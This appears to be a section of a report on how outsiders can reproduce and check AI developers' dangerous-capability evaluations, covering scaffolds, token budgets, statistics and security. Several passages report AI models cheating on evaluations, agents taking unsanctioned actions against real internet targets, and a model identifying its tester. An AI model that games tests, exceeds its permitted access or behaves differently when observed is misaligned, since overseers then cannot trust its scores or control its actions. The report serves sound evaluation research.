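Developers can also limit the damage from leaks by holding back part of a test. If the questions are harmless, a developer could publish a random half, which outsiders could rerun at any time, and keep the other half private. If a later model did much better on the public half than on the private one, it had probably seen the public questions in training. But with 100 questions in each half, a gap of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. If the questions are hazardous, the developer could give one half to an institute instead of publishing it.

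### One model, two scaffolds

Two teams using the same model and tasks can get very different scores if their scaffolds differ. A clear recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games in which an agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC-AGI-3 is not a dangerous capability evaluation, but like cyber tests, it requires agents to explore a system over many steps and remember what they have found.

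ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds (ARC Prize calls them harnesses). With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations so that the model can use its earlier work. In September 2026, Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

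Those two scores also come from runs in which the model did different amounts of reasoning before each move. ARC Prize's results for the four highest effort levels make it possible to separate the effects of the two differences.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
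| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |

Reducing the effort setting from max to medium lowers the score by 24 points with the Standard harness but barely changes it with the Provider Adapter harness. A team that had used only the Provider Adapter harness could reasonably have concluded that the setting didn't matter and left it out of its report. An outsider with a simpler scaffold would then not have learned from the report that the setting could change the score so much.

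Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that ARC Prize also revised five published metrics after Astra's launch, so anyone comparing a new result with the published figures should note their date.

A scaffold can also change which model looks stronger. In the official ARC-AGI-3 test, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI then ran its own model with retained reasoning and compaction and got 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded that general settings available to all customers are fair, but software built for the benchmark is not. He was willing to accept uneven comparisons caused by using different settings for different companies' models, as long as testers clearly report the settings and the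 cost.

Chollet's rule is sensible for comparing models but too strict for estimating danger. Attackers can write software for a specific job, so a cyber evaluation should allow a scaffold built for breaking into networks, but not one that contains hints about the test's answers. For a claim that a model is below a threshold, the higher score is usually the relevant one if an attacker could get the scaffold that produced it. To check that score, an outsider needs the developer's scaffold or clear instructions for building it.

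OpenAI has provided such instructions at least once. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it gave METR a guide for third-party assessors on setting up its Codex harness.

### How cheating changes a score

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's evaluation that the result depended mainly on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its own standard scaffold.

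The rule for scoring cheating affects an agent's result. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, with 40 honest successes, 20 successes by cheating and 40 failures. It scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if cheating counts as success, and 50% (40 out of 80) if the testers discard the runs with cheating.

METR's estimates of the model's time horizon were much further apart. R&D World gives all three:

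| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |

The tasks in METR's test take people between a few minutes and a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. An estimate of 270 hours is therefore far longer than any task the model attempted, and a few extra successes on the longest tasks can change it substantially. Discarding the attempts also removed data from some of the most informative tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

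All three figures came from the same attempts, so a rerun would not settle which is right. Another team could get different figures from identical transcripts if it used a different method to detect cheating. To reproduce METR's numbers, it would need the scoring rule, METR's definition of cheating, and METR's decision on whether each attempt involved cheating.

No single rule for scoring cheating suits every purpose. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it may not have used. Testers should choose a main rule in advance and also publish the results under the others. When the results are as far apart as 11 and 270 hours, the lower one is too weak to support a claim that the model is safe.

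Cheating can affect cyber scores too. In July 2026, UK AISI warned in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that a model may seem to have a capability when it has only exploited the task or its environment. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. UK AISI considers these rates lower bounds because its monitoring may have missed some cases.

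GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of attempted cheating, at 67 of 475 runs. Counting those runs as successes instead of failures could raise its score by up to 14 points, though the effect would be smaller if some of the attempts did not work. A difference in cheating rates could also distort an argument that a new model is no more capable than an old one, especially if the testers checked only one of them for cheating.

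Evaluators may therefore need to recheck old results. CAISI built a tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. Outsiders could search a developer's transcripts in the same way and recompute the score without access to the model.

### Inspect, Inspect Evals and the Engineering Playbook

Shared software removes some of the accidental differences between teams. In May 2024 UK AISI released its open-source evaluation toolkit, Inspect, which gives testers a common way to set up tasks with several steps, run them on different companies' models, score the answers and keep detailed logs. Apollo Research replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR built its evaluation platform on top of it. Both examples come from UK AISI's own announcement.

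A developer that wrote its test in Inspect could hand over the task, the scoring program and the logs in a format that many outsiders already know. This would shorten the set-up for a rerun. It would also make re-analysis easier, because outsiders could read the logs with familiar tools.

Inspect Evals, a companion project, contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Two teams can run the same benchmark code instead of writing their own versions, which can prevent mismatches like the one with ProtocolQA. Inspect itself has had more than 240 contributors, and a correction to a task or scoring rule can change the result, so both teams still need to use the same release of the code.

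In June 2026 UK AISI added the Engineering Playbook, a guide to the other infrastructure that evaluations need. It has five parts, which teams can adopt separately. Evaluate is the testing framework. Isolate covers ways of containing the tests, with stricter containment for riskier work. Connect covers connections to model providers, including records of what researchers sent and how much it cost. Run covers the researchers' own machines, data and computing power, and Scale explains how to host the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

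These tools standardise how teams run and record a test, but not most of its content. Two teams could both use Inspect and still choose different questions, rubrics, prompts and rules on cheating. Inspect Evals covers open benchmarks, so it doesn't help with the private questions that matter most in biology. If a developer reports only that it used Inspect, outsiders still lack most of what they need. The task's name and version, with the full configuration, would be far more useful.

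### Secure places to run cyber tests

Rerunning a cyber test can harm people not involved in it. An outside evaluator has to run an agent that may be good at breaking into computers, often with the developer's filters turned off. The agent may also need internet access to use the tools a real attacker would have.

UK AISI worked under these conditions in July 2026, in 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. It deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real internet targets outside the test, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*.

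UK AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. The institute could then resume most of its evaluation work, though it described these changes as a first phase.

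If one of the best-equipped public testers needed weeks of security work before it could continue, a university group or small nonprofit should not run the most dangerous cyber tests on its ordinary machines. A developer has good reason to withhold such a test from a team without secure infrastructure, but much less reason to refuse a team that can meet the same security standard as the developer's own testers.

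Safety measures can also change the score. Suppose a developer lets its agent download any tool and reports that the agent broke into seven of ten networks. An institute with tighter controls blocks most downloads, and the agent breaks into four. The institute could put copies of approved tools inside the test network, but the agent might have used a tool that nobody thought to copy. The institute should therefore record what the agent could access during the rerun, and if possible the developer should repeat some of its runs under the institute's restrictions.

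Sometimes the testers themselves don't know what the agent can access. In an evaluation by the security company Irregular, an OpenAI model was told it had no internet access when it did. According to *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, Irregular traced incidents disclosed by several of its customers to a single fault in one scenario. Rerunning an evaluation in the same faulty environment could reproduce both the original score and the danger. The commentary argues that evaluators should record the version and configuration used for each run, so that they can find every result affected by a fault discovered later. Outsiders would need the same record to match the environment.

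The model may also identify the test environment. UK AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute and one of its staff. A model that behaves differently when it can identify its tester could score differently with a developer than with an institute, even if their set-ups were otherwise identical.

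When outside evaluators build their own ranges, developers depend on them to reproduce the results, a reversal of the usual relationship. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range used for GPT-6.2 Astra's December 2026 result. The range has stronger defences than the institute's earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI could not repeat the test without the range or an exact copy. Because the designers planted no route, a grader cannot compare the agent's steps with an intended solution and has to check what the agent achieved.

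### Human uplift trials

Outsiders can rarely rerun a human uplift trial. The original participants have already practised the task, so a rerun needs new people with similar skills, including a control group that works without the model. It also needs supervisors and sometimes a laboratory.

The conditions also change over time. A control group today may find better instructions online than a control group in 2025 could, or get help from an AI system built into a search engine. If the control group performs better, the measured uplift falls, even if the model is the same. The outsider may not know the original methods either, because the Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping the methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or fully private.

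Re-analysis is often more practical. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 describes a controlled trial of how much the model helped people to acquire bioweapons and plan their use. McCaslin and colleagues note that such a trial has limited value if outsiders can't scrutinise its methods. For a re-analysis, the developer would share each participant's group, relevant experience and score, and whether they finished.

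Suppose a trial starts with 30 novices in a control group and 30 in a group that can use the model. Ten drop out of the control group and two drop out of the model group. The developer leaves out the dropouts and reports that 8 of 20 people succeeded without the model (40%) and 14 of 28 with it (50%), an uplift of 10 percentage points. An outsider with the full data counts everyone who started and gets success rates of 8 of 30 (27%) and 14 of 30 (47%), an uplift of 20 points. If the people without the model dropped out because they were stuck, the outsider's figure is the better estimate.

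Repeating this trial would be expensive and add little, because an outsider could not tell an error in the first trial from chance. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval around the 20-point result runs from about −4 to 44. If someone repeated the trial in exactly the same way, the new result would differ from the first by at least 20 points about a quarter of the time.

The same data would let an outsider check whether the two groups had similar experience at the start and whether the result depends on one or two people. Access to the participants' written work would let experts grade it again without knowing who had used the model. Transcripts of the participants' conversations with the model would show how many used it and how often it refused to help. If half of the group with the model barely used it, a small uplift would be weak evidence that the model is harmless.

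Re-analysis can't establish how well the participants would have done with more training in using the model, or whether the task resembles a real attack. It also raises a privacy problem, because university, degree and age together can identify someone in a group of 30. The developer can remove or blur these details and give access only under a confidentiality agreement. The developer also needs the participants' consent to share their data, which is much easier to get before the trial than afterwards.

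## Compute, repeated runs and when two results agree

Two teams with the same checkpoint, tasks, grader and scaffold can still get different scores. One may have let the model work longer on each task, or the difference may be due to chance. An outside evaluator has to separate these causes before saying whether a developer's result can be reproduced.

### How the token budget changes the score

Testers limit how much an agent can do on a task before they count the attempt as a failure. The limit, or budget, is often set in tokens, covering everything the model reads and writes. It can also be set in turns, time or money.

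Older models often got stuck early, so a larger budget rarely helped them, as the institutes saw with one model in their joint exercise of 2025. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that models released from November 2025 onward, by contrast, kept improving as the budget grew. UK AISI and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks with far larger budgets than usual, 50 million tokens per attempt at UK AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. The newer models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

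In UK AISI's tests, success rates rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. The institute gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds a little over five points. If the developer allowed this model 2 million tokens and an outsider allowed it 4 million, the outsider would get a score about five points higher, with everything else the same.

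McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended this work to other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with five attempts per task under each of two conditions. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above what published evaluations typically allow.

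| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

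The software gains are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the institute's research from mid-2026, reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks, but from a starting budget of 1 million tokens. The figures are compatible, and they show how much the apparent effect of compute depends on the starting budget.

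McFadyen and colleagues also analysed UK AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens. They treated a model as having levelled off if its score grew by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, estimated from the last doubling before the limit. For example, if a score rises from 60% at 25 million tokens to 61.5% at 50 million, the rate is 1.5 divided by 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2), or about five points per tenfold increase. None of the ten models had levelled off on the cyber tasks, so their scores at 50 million tokens are only a lower bound on what they could do.

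The token budget is only part of the help an agent gets. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. If a model report stated the token budget but omitted the number of submissions and the feedback, an outsider would still have to guess how much help the agent got.

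### Perfect scores under a tight limit

UK AISI sets the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures cyber time horizons, so that it can compare models over time. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Even with this limit, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take human experts eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six, and solved the sixth on every attempt once UK AISI removed the limit.

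In May, the institute could not calculate a time horizon at larger token budgets because success rates were too high. In a later summary, it used a statistical model to estimate one. For the strongest models, the length of task they complete 80% of the time rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours in May, so the 14-hour figure probably relies on extrapolation.

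Tests this easy are also a poor choice for a rerun. If a model scores 100% with both a good and a mediocre scaffold, two teams will get the same score even though their set-ups differ. Scores can differ more on harder tests, but these need much larger token budgets. UK AISI runs its cyber ranges with 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. With a budget under 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a range that would take an expert about 20 hours.

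A small token budget can also favour a developer that argues its new model is no more dangerous than an older one. UK AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens. Suppose the older model scores 30% with 2.5 million tokens and 35% with 50 million, while the new one scores 33% and 55%. At the small budget the two look almost equal, and a rerun at that budget would give similar scores. An outsider would have to repeat the comparison with more tokens to find the larger gap.

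An institute that allowed more tokens than the developer did can use the joint exercise's method and count only the successes that came within the developer's limit. It can compare that score with the developer's and use its full score to show what the model does with more compute. The method assumes that the model was not told its budget, since a model told to finish quickly might have worked differently.

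METR (2026) suggests that the raw score at a reasonable budget is enough when extra spending hardly changes it, but that the measure has to account for spending when the returns are high. For recent models on cyber tasks, a developer should therefore publish the curve of score against spending, or at least the scores at several budgets.

### What the runs cost and who pays

Published costs per run are modest. UK AISI reports that a cyber run at its limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost under $1 for easier challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

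Some tests cost much more. Pilditch (2026) notes in *Knowing When to Stop* that single tasks in some agent benchmarks use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. Running 100 such tasks five times each, at $300 per attempt, would cost $150,000. For most reruns, though, computing is probably a small part of the total cost. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of even a limited audit at $300,000 or more.

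UK AISI does not say whether the developers charged for the tokens in its cyber study. The British government funds the institute, so taxpayers cover any charges. Private testers may get help from the developer, and OpenAI offers them payment or free use of its models. Free use can let the developer decide how many tokens the tester has. A tester with a small allowance will tend to get a lower score, which usually suits the developer. The report should therefore say who set the token budget and whether the tester wanted a larger one.

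Irregular also calculates cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $50. It tends to be high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, then falls, and rises again when extra tokens only prolong attempts that will fail. UK AISI and Irregular suggest finding the budget where cost per success is lowest, to avoid overspending. That budget makes sense for estimating what an attack would cost, but it is a doubtful stopping point for a claim that a model is safe, because a wealthy attacker could spend more. UK AISI is separately working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether more compute still lets the model solve harder tasks.

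### Chance, tasks and settings

With the budgets matched, a difference between two scores can come from chance, from the choice of tasks or from some other setting. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the first two. A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, which he calls prediction noise. A different set of equally good questions may also happen to be easier or harder, which he calls data noise. The two variances add up:

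Total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance between runs

A rerun uses the same questions, so it has only prediction noise, which is the randomness in the model's answers. An independent test also has data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. More runs reduce only the prediction noise.

A changed setting works differently from either. If one team's parser misses correct answers, as Singapore's did in the institutes' maths pilot, that team's score will be too low however many times it runs the test. More runs make the wrong score more precise, but they also help to reveal that something has changed, because chance becomes a less plausible explanation for the gap between the teams' scores.

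### An eight-point gap on 100 tasks

Suppose a developer and an institute each run the same model once on 100 tasks. The developer reports 62% and the institute finds 54%. A simple way to judge the gap is to compare it with its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. For two separate samples, the standard error (SE) of the difference between proportions p₁ and p₂ is:

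SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The standard error of the difference is √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.54 × 0.46/100), or about 7.0 percentage points. The eight-point gap is 1.15 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 25% of the time, so this comparison gives little reason to suspect a problem.

But the formula treats the teams as if each had drawn its own 100 tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing scores question by question wherever possible, because questions that score high in one set of results usually score high in the other. To do this, the institute needs the developer's result for each task, not just the overall 62%.

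Suppose the model solved 50 tasks in both teams' runs, 34 in neither, 12 only in the developer's and 4 only in the institute's. The 84 tasks with matching outcomes don't show which set-up is better, so the comparison depends on the other 16. If the set-ups were identical, each of these 16 would be equally likely to be solved in either team's run, and the probability of 12 or more being solved in the developer's run would be 3.8%. Counting equally lopsided results in the institute's favour doubles this, so the exact two-sided p-value is about 0.08.

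Miller's paired formula gives a standard error of 3.9 points, so the gap is 2.03 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.04. The formula relies on an approximation that works best with many tasks, so the exact test is safer when only 16 outcomes differ. On the same data, the exact test gives a p-value above the conventional 0.05 threshold and Miller's formula gives one below it, so the threshold is a poor basis for judging whether a developer's report was accurate.

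The 16 mismatches also give a rough idea of the noise. If chance caused all of them, the standard errors of the difference between the teams would be as follows.

| Source of the difference | One run per task | Five runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance between runs, same 100 tasks | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Choice of tasks, if each team drew its own 100 | 5.7 points | 5.7 points |
| Both together | 7.0 points | 6.0 points |

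With five runs of the same tasks, an eight-point gap would be about 4.5 standard errors, and the institute could be confident that the set-ups differed. With separate sets of tasks, the extra runs would hardly help. Wang gives a similar example from HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. When two models each score about 50%, the gap between them normally has to be at least 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing the questions and averaging over many runs can reduce that to between two and four points.

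Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature, because doing so can change the average score and increase the variation between questions. For an outsider, it would also change one of the developer's settings, which defeats the purpose of a rerun.

Questions that come in groups, such as ten about the same virus, provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions, because a model that misunderstands the virus may get all ten wrong. In Miller's analysis of a reading test with many questions on each passage, accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large.

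### How many tasks it takes

Before running anything, the institute can work out what size of gap it has a good chance of detecting. To detect a true gap of d with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs this many tasks per side if the samples are separate:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/d²

For scores of 60% and 55%, this is 7.84 × 0.4875/0.0025, or about 1,500 tasks per side. The software library *evalci* (2026) automates this kind of calculation.

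Few dangerous capability tests are that large. Writing more tasks is slow and expensive, and the developer could not add them to a test it has already reported. Pairing the results by task greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. With the noise in the example above, five runs of the same 100 tasks, or 500 attempts on each side, would be enough to detect a five-point gap. At $10 an attempt, the institute's runs would cost $5,000.

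Some tests are too small even for that. UK AISI reported that on The Last Ones, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the models were equally capable, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. Likewise, if a developer reported 6 out of 10 and an institute got 3 out of 10, they would have almost no evidence about whether their set-ups differed.

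### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

A significance test checks whether there is good evidence of a gap between two results. A non-significant result may mean that there is no gap, or that there is too little evidence to detect one. Treating the developer's 62% and the institute's 54% as separate samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about −6 to 22 points. The data are therefore consistent with both perfect agreement and a 20-point overstatement by the developer.

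Relying on statistical significance would also reward weak checks. An institute that ran only ten tasks would very rarely find a significant difference, and the developer could then announce that outsiders had found nothing wrong.

It is better to set a tolerance in advance, meaning the largest gap that would not matter. The two results agree if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the tolerance, and disagree if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the comparison is undecided, and the team needs more runs. With a tolerance of five points either way, the paired comparison above is undecided, because its interval runs from about 0.3 to 15.7 points.

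Establishing agreement under this rule takes more runs. With one run per task, the interval would extend almost eight points on either side of the observed gap, so the teams could never show agreement within five points, even if their scores were identical. Two identical set-ups would pass about 60% of the time with five runs per task and about 82% of the time with seven.

The tolerance should depend on how close the developer's score is to the risk threshold. In the virology example, the developer reports 43% and the threshold is 50%. A tolerance of ten points would be too wide, because a score of 52% would count as agreement even though it is above the threshold. The institute might choose three points, so that the highest score counted as agreement would be 46%. If the developer had reported 20%, a tolerance of ten points would be reasonable for the decision about risk.

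A wide tolerance can still hide a mistake that matters elsewhere. The parser error in the maths pilot lowered Singapore's score by 6.5 points, a difference that would have fallen within a ten-point tolerance. The same parser might then distort a later result much closer to the threshold. An institute therefore needs a narrower tolerance to check the quality of the developer's software than to check only the decision. It could set both tolerances before the rerun and report the two verdicts separately.

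The direction of the difference between two scores also matters. If a developer reports a score of 43% and concludes that its model is below a threshold, an outside score of 50% undermines that conclusion, while 36% does not, although someone should find out why it is lower. A one-sided rule that the outsider's interval must stay below the threshold assesses risk more directly than any comparison of the two scores.

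In one published example, Pilditch, who works at UK AISI, used a tolerance band of two points either way to compare full evaluations with shortened ones. Two of his three pass-or-fail tests were undecided at that width, and both passed with a wider band. Because the width can change the verdict, the teams should choose it before they see the results. Neither his band nor the 5% threshold in Ghosh and colleagues' database is connected to a level of risk.

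### How large a spot-check should be

Spot-checks involve a different calculation, because the outsider is looking for individual errors. Suppose 10 of a test's 200 grades are wrong and an outsider checks 20 at random. The probability of missing every wrong grade is:

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

The outsider therefore has about a 66% chance of finding at least one wrong grade, and would have to check about 51 grades to raise that chance to 95%.

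Even if the outsider checks 20 of the 200 grades and finds no errors, as many as 26 of the 200 could plausibly be wrong. If the grader had wrongly failed all 26 answers, the true score would be 13 percentage points higher than the reported one.

The threshold can also determine how many grades to check. A model that scores 43% on 200 tasks needs 14 more passes to reach a 50% threshold. If 14 of the 200 grades are wrong, the outsider has to check about 38 to be 95% sure of finding at least one error. Finding one would not prove that the score was seven points too low, but it would justify checking many more.

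Outsiders can do better by checking the answers most likely to change the conclusion. If the claim is that a model is below a threshold, those are the answers marked wrong. A score of 43% leaves 114 of them. If all 10 errors are among these 114 and the outsider draws all 20 checks from them, the chance of finding at least one error rises from 66% to 87%. In agent tests, outsiders also need to check some of the passes, because UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

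These figures apply to regrading, where a careful expert can tell whether a particular grade is right. Rerunning 20 tasks is much less informative. With the noise from the earlier example, the standard error of the difference is about nine points, so the rerun would catch a broken tool or the wrong checkpoint but could easily miss a ten-point gap. An outsider who can afford 100 attempts may do better to run 20 tasks five times each, if the aim is to check whether those particular results repeat.

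### Deciding when to stop

Most evaluations run every task the same number of times, fixed in advance. This can waste runs on tasks the model always solves and leave too few for tasks where its results vary. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that works with the institute's Inspect software and ends the runs once the estimate is precise enough.

The tester first sets a maximum width, such as five points, for the range in which the model's true success rate probably lies. As results come in, optstop recalculates this range for each task and for the whole group of tasks, using a statistical model that lets results on one task inform estimates for the others. It stops the evaluation when the range is no wider than that maximum or when further runs barely narrow it. Otherwise, the evaluation runs to its planned end.

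In Pilditch's main trial, each of nine evaluations had about 200 questions and ten runs per question. The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. Scores changed by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 points at most. The savings were smaller for pass-or-fail scores than for scores on a continuous scale, at 59% to 84%, because a pass or fail carries less information. Pilditch used public benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, and he expects smaller savings for evaluations that start with fewer runs. An agent test with five attempts per task has far fewer runs to cut.

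Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare. If a model can carry out an attack in 1% of attempts, there is about a 90% chance that ten attempts will all fail, making the estimate look like a precise zero. When the measured success rate falls below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the range by five before comparing it with the target, which forces more runs. None of the nine evaluations had a success rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, so Pilditch tested it separately.

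The ranges can also be too narrow. In one of his simulations of pass-or-fail scores, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A developer that compares an optstop result with a threshold should allow for this, especially if the score is close to the threshold. The tool also assumes tasks arrive in random order. If the easy ones come first, it might stop before reaching the hard ones.

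An outsider can apply optstop to a developer's finished logs to check whether the developer stopped too late or too soon. Using it during a rerun is riskier, because its target is the precision of one score, not of the difference between two. It may also end the rerun before the institute has run every task in the developer's test, leaving fewer tasks to compare directly. The institute should run all the shared tasks at least once and use optstop only to set the number of repeats for each. The institute should also avoid stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant. A team that checks after every batch and stops at the first p-value under 0.05 will report false disagreements far more than 5% of the time.

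## Cases in which outside results differed from developers' results

It seems to be very rare for an outsider to get to run a developer's dangerous capability test. For the leading closed models, there appears to be no public case of an outsider rerunning such a test with the developer's own tasks, settings and checkpoint. Outsiders have mostly published results from their own tests of the same models. Readers can still compare these results with the developer's figures, or with the developer's account of what the outsider found. For one test, the developer and the outsider used nearly the same questions.

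### Two runs of SecureBio's virology questions

OpenAI runs a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test on its own models, and SecureBio runs the test on the same models before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported a score of 55.5% on 350 of SecureBio's questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54%, and OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work gives 53.5%. Both teams used the harder format that SecureBio recommends. SecureBio had access to several checkpoints with OpenAI's biological filters off, and reported on the one OpenAI described as the representative launch candidate.

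The gap is only about two points, but its cause isn't clear. In April, SecureBio described the test as having 322 questions, 28 fewer than OpenAI used. If OpenAI's set contains all 322 and nothing else differed, GPT-5.5 must have answered about 22 of the other 28 correctly. That is 79%, compared with 53.5% on the rest, so the extra questions could explain the whole gap only if they were much easier. SecureBio ran the questions on GPT-5.5 at least ten times and put the margin of error at 0.3 points, so chance probably had little effect on its result. OpenAI's description of the test doesn't give the number of runs. The teams may also have used different checkpoints or allowed the model different amounts of reasoning.

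Both results support the same decision about risk, because both are more than 20 points above OpenAI's threshold of 31%, its estimate of what a virologist at the 80th percentile would score. The match is weaker evidence of OpenAI's honesty, because a developer has little to gain from inventing a score above its own threshold. An outside check would be more informative on the tests where the model scored below the threshold.

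| OpenAI's biology test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Threshold | Outside result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 55.5% | 31% | 53.5% |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.0% | 36.4% | None listed |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 43.5% | 54% | None listed |
| Predicting which variants of a gene-therapy virus will assemble (rank correlation) | 0.529 | 0.600 | None listed |
| Picking the one protein in five that binds to a target | Below threshold | 30% | None listed |
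| Designing DNA that binds to chosen proteins (win rate over a free tool) | Below threshold | 90% | None listed |

After its report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI lowered its threshold for protein binding from 50% to 30%, so a weaker model would now cause concern, and raised its threshold for DNA design from 80% to 90%, so only a stronger one would. It cites a survey of 20 independent experts for both changes. An outsider who reproduced the scores exactly would still need to check whether the model would have stayed below the earlier thresholds.

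Refusals would complicate a rerun of another OpenAI test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that people usually pick up only in a laboratory. GPT-5.4 scored 65% without any adjustment for refusals and 83.8% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. The threshold is 80%, so whether the model exceeds it depends on how refusals are scored.

### SecureBio's findings in OpenAI's reports

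OpenAI summarizes SecureBio's findings in its model reports, and SecureBio publishes its own account. Comparing the two shows a different kind of discrepancy, between the developer's and the outsider's descriptions of the same outside test.

The 23 April 2026 version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* states that the checkpoints SecureBio tested had "stronger guardrails" against giving out dangerous knowledge than the previous leading OpenAI model. The later web version (2026) drops that claim and describes the checkpoints' behaviour as consistent with earlier models such as GPT-5.4. This description uses the same words as SecureBio's own report, including "we found", so it reads as if OpenAI had done the testing.

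The new wording fits the evidence better. In SecureBio's refusal test, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 had. But the GPT-5.4 figure included OpenAI's outer filters, which were off for GPT-5.5, so SecureBio drew no clear conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse in normal use. These results were not enough to support a claim of stronger guardrails. OpenAI's note on updates to the report mentions only new information about safeguards for API customers, so readers of the current version would not learn that the sentence about SecureBio had changed, or why. The first wording could have come from an early draft of SecureBio's findings or from OpenAI's own summary of them.

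GPT-5.5's score also changed on another SecureBio test, World-Class Bio, a set of 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 gives the score as 53.2%, with a margin of 0.6 points, but OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 gives it as 59.7%. SecureBio's own account is consistent with the higher figure, since it puts GPT-5.6's 68% about nine points above GPT-5.5's score. With the original figure, the gain would have been 15 points.

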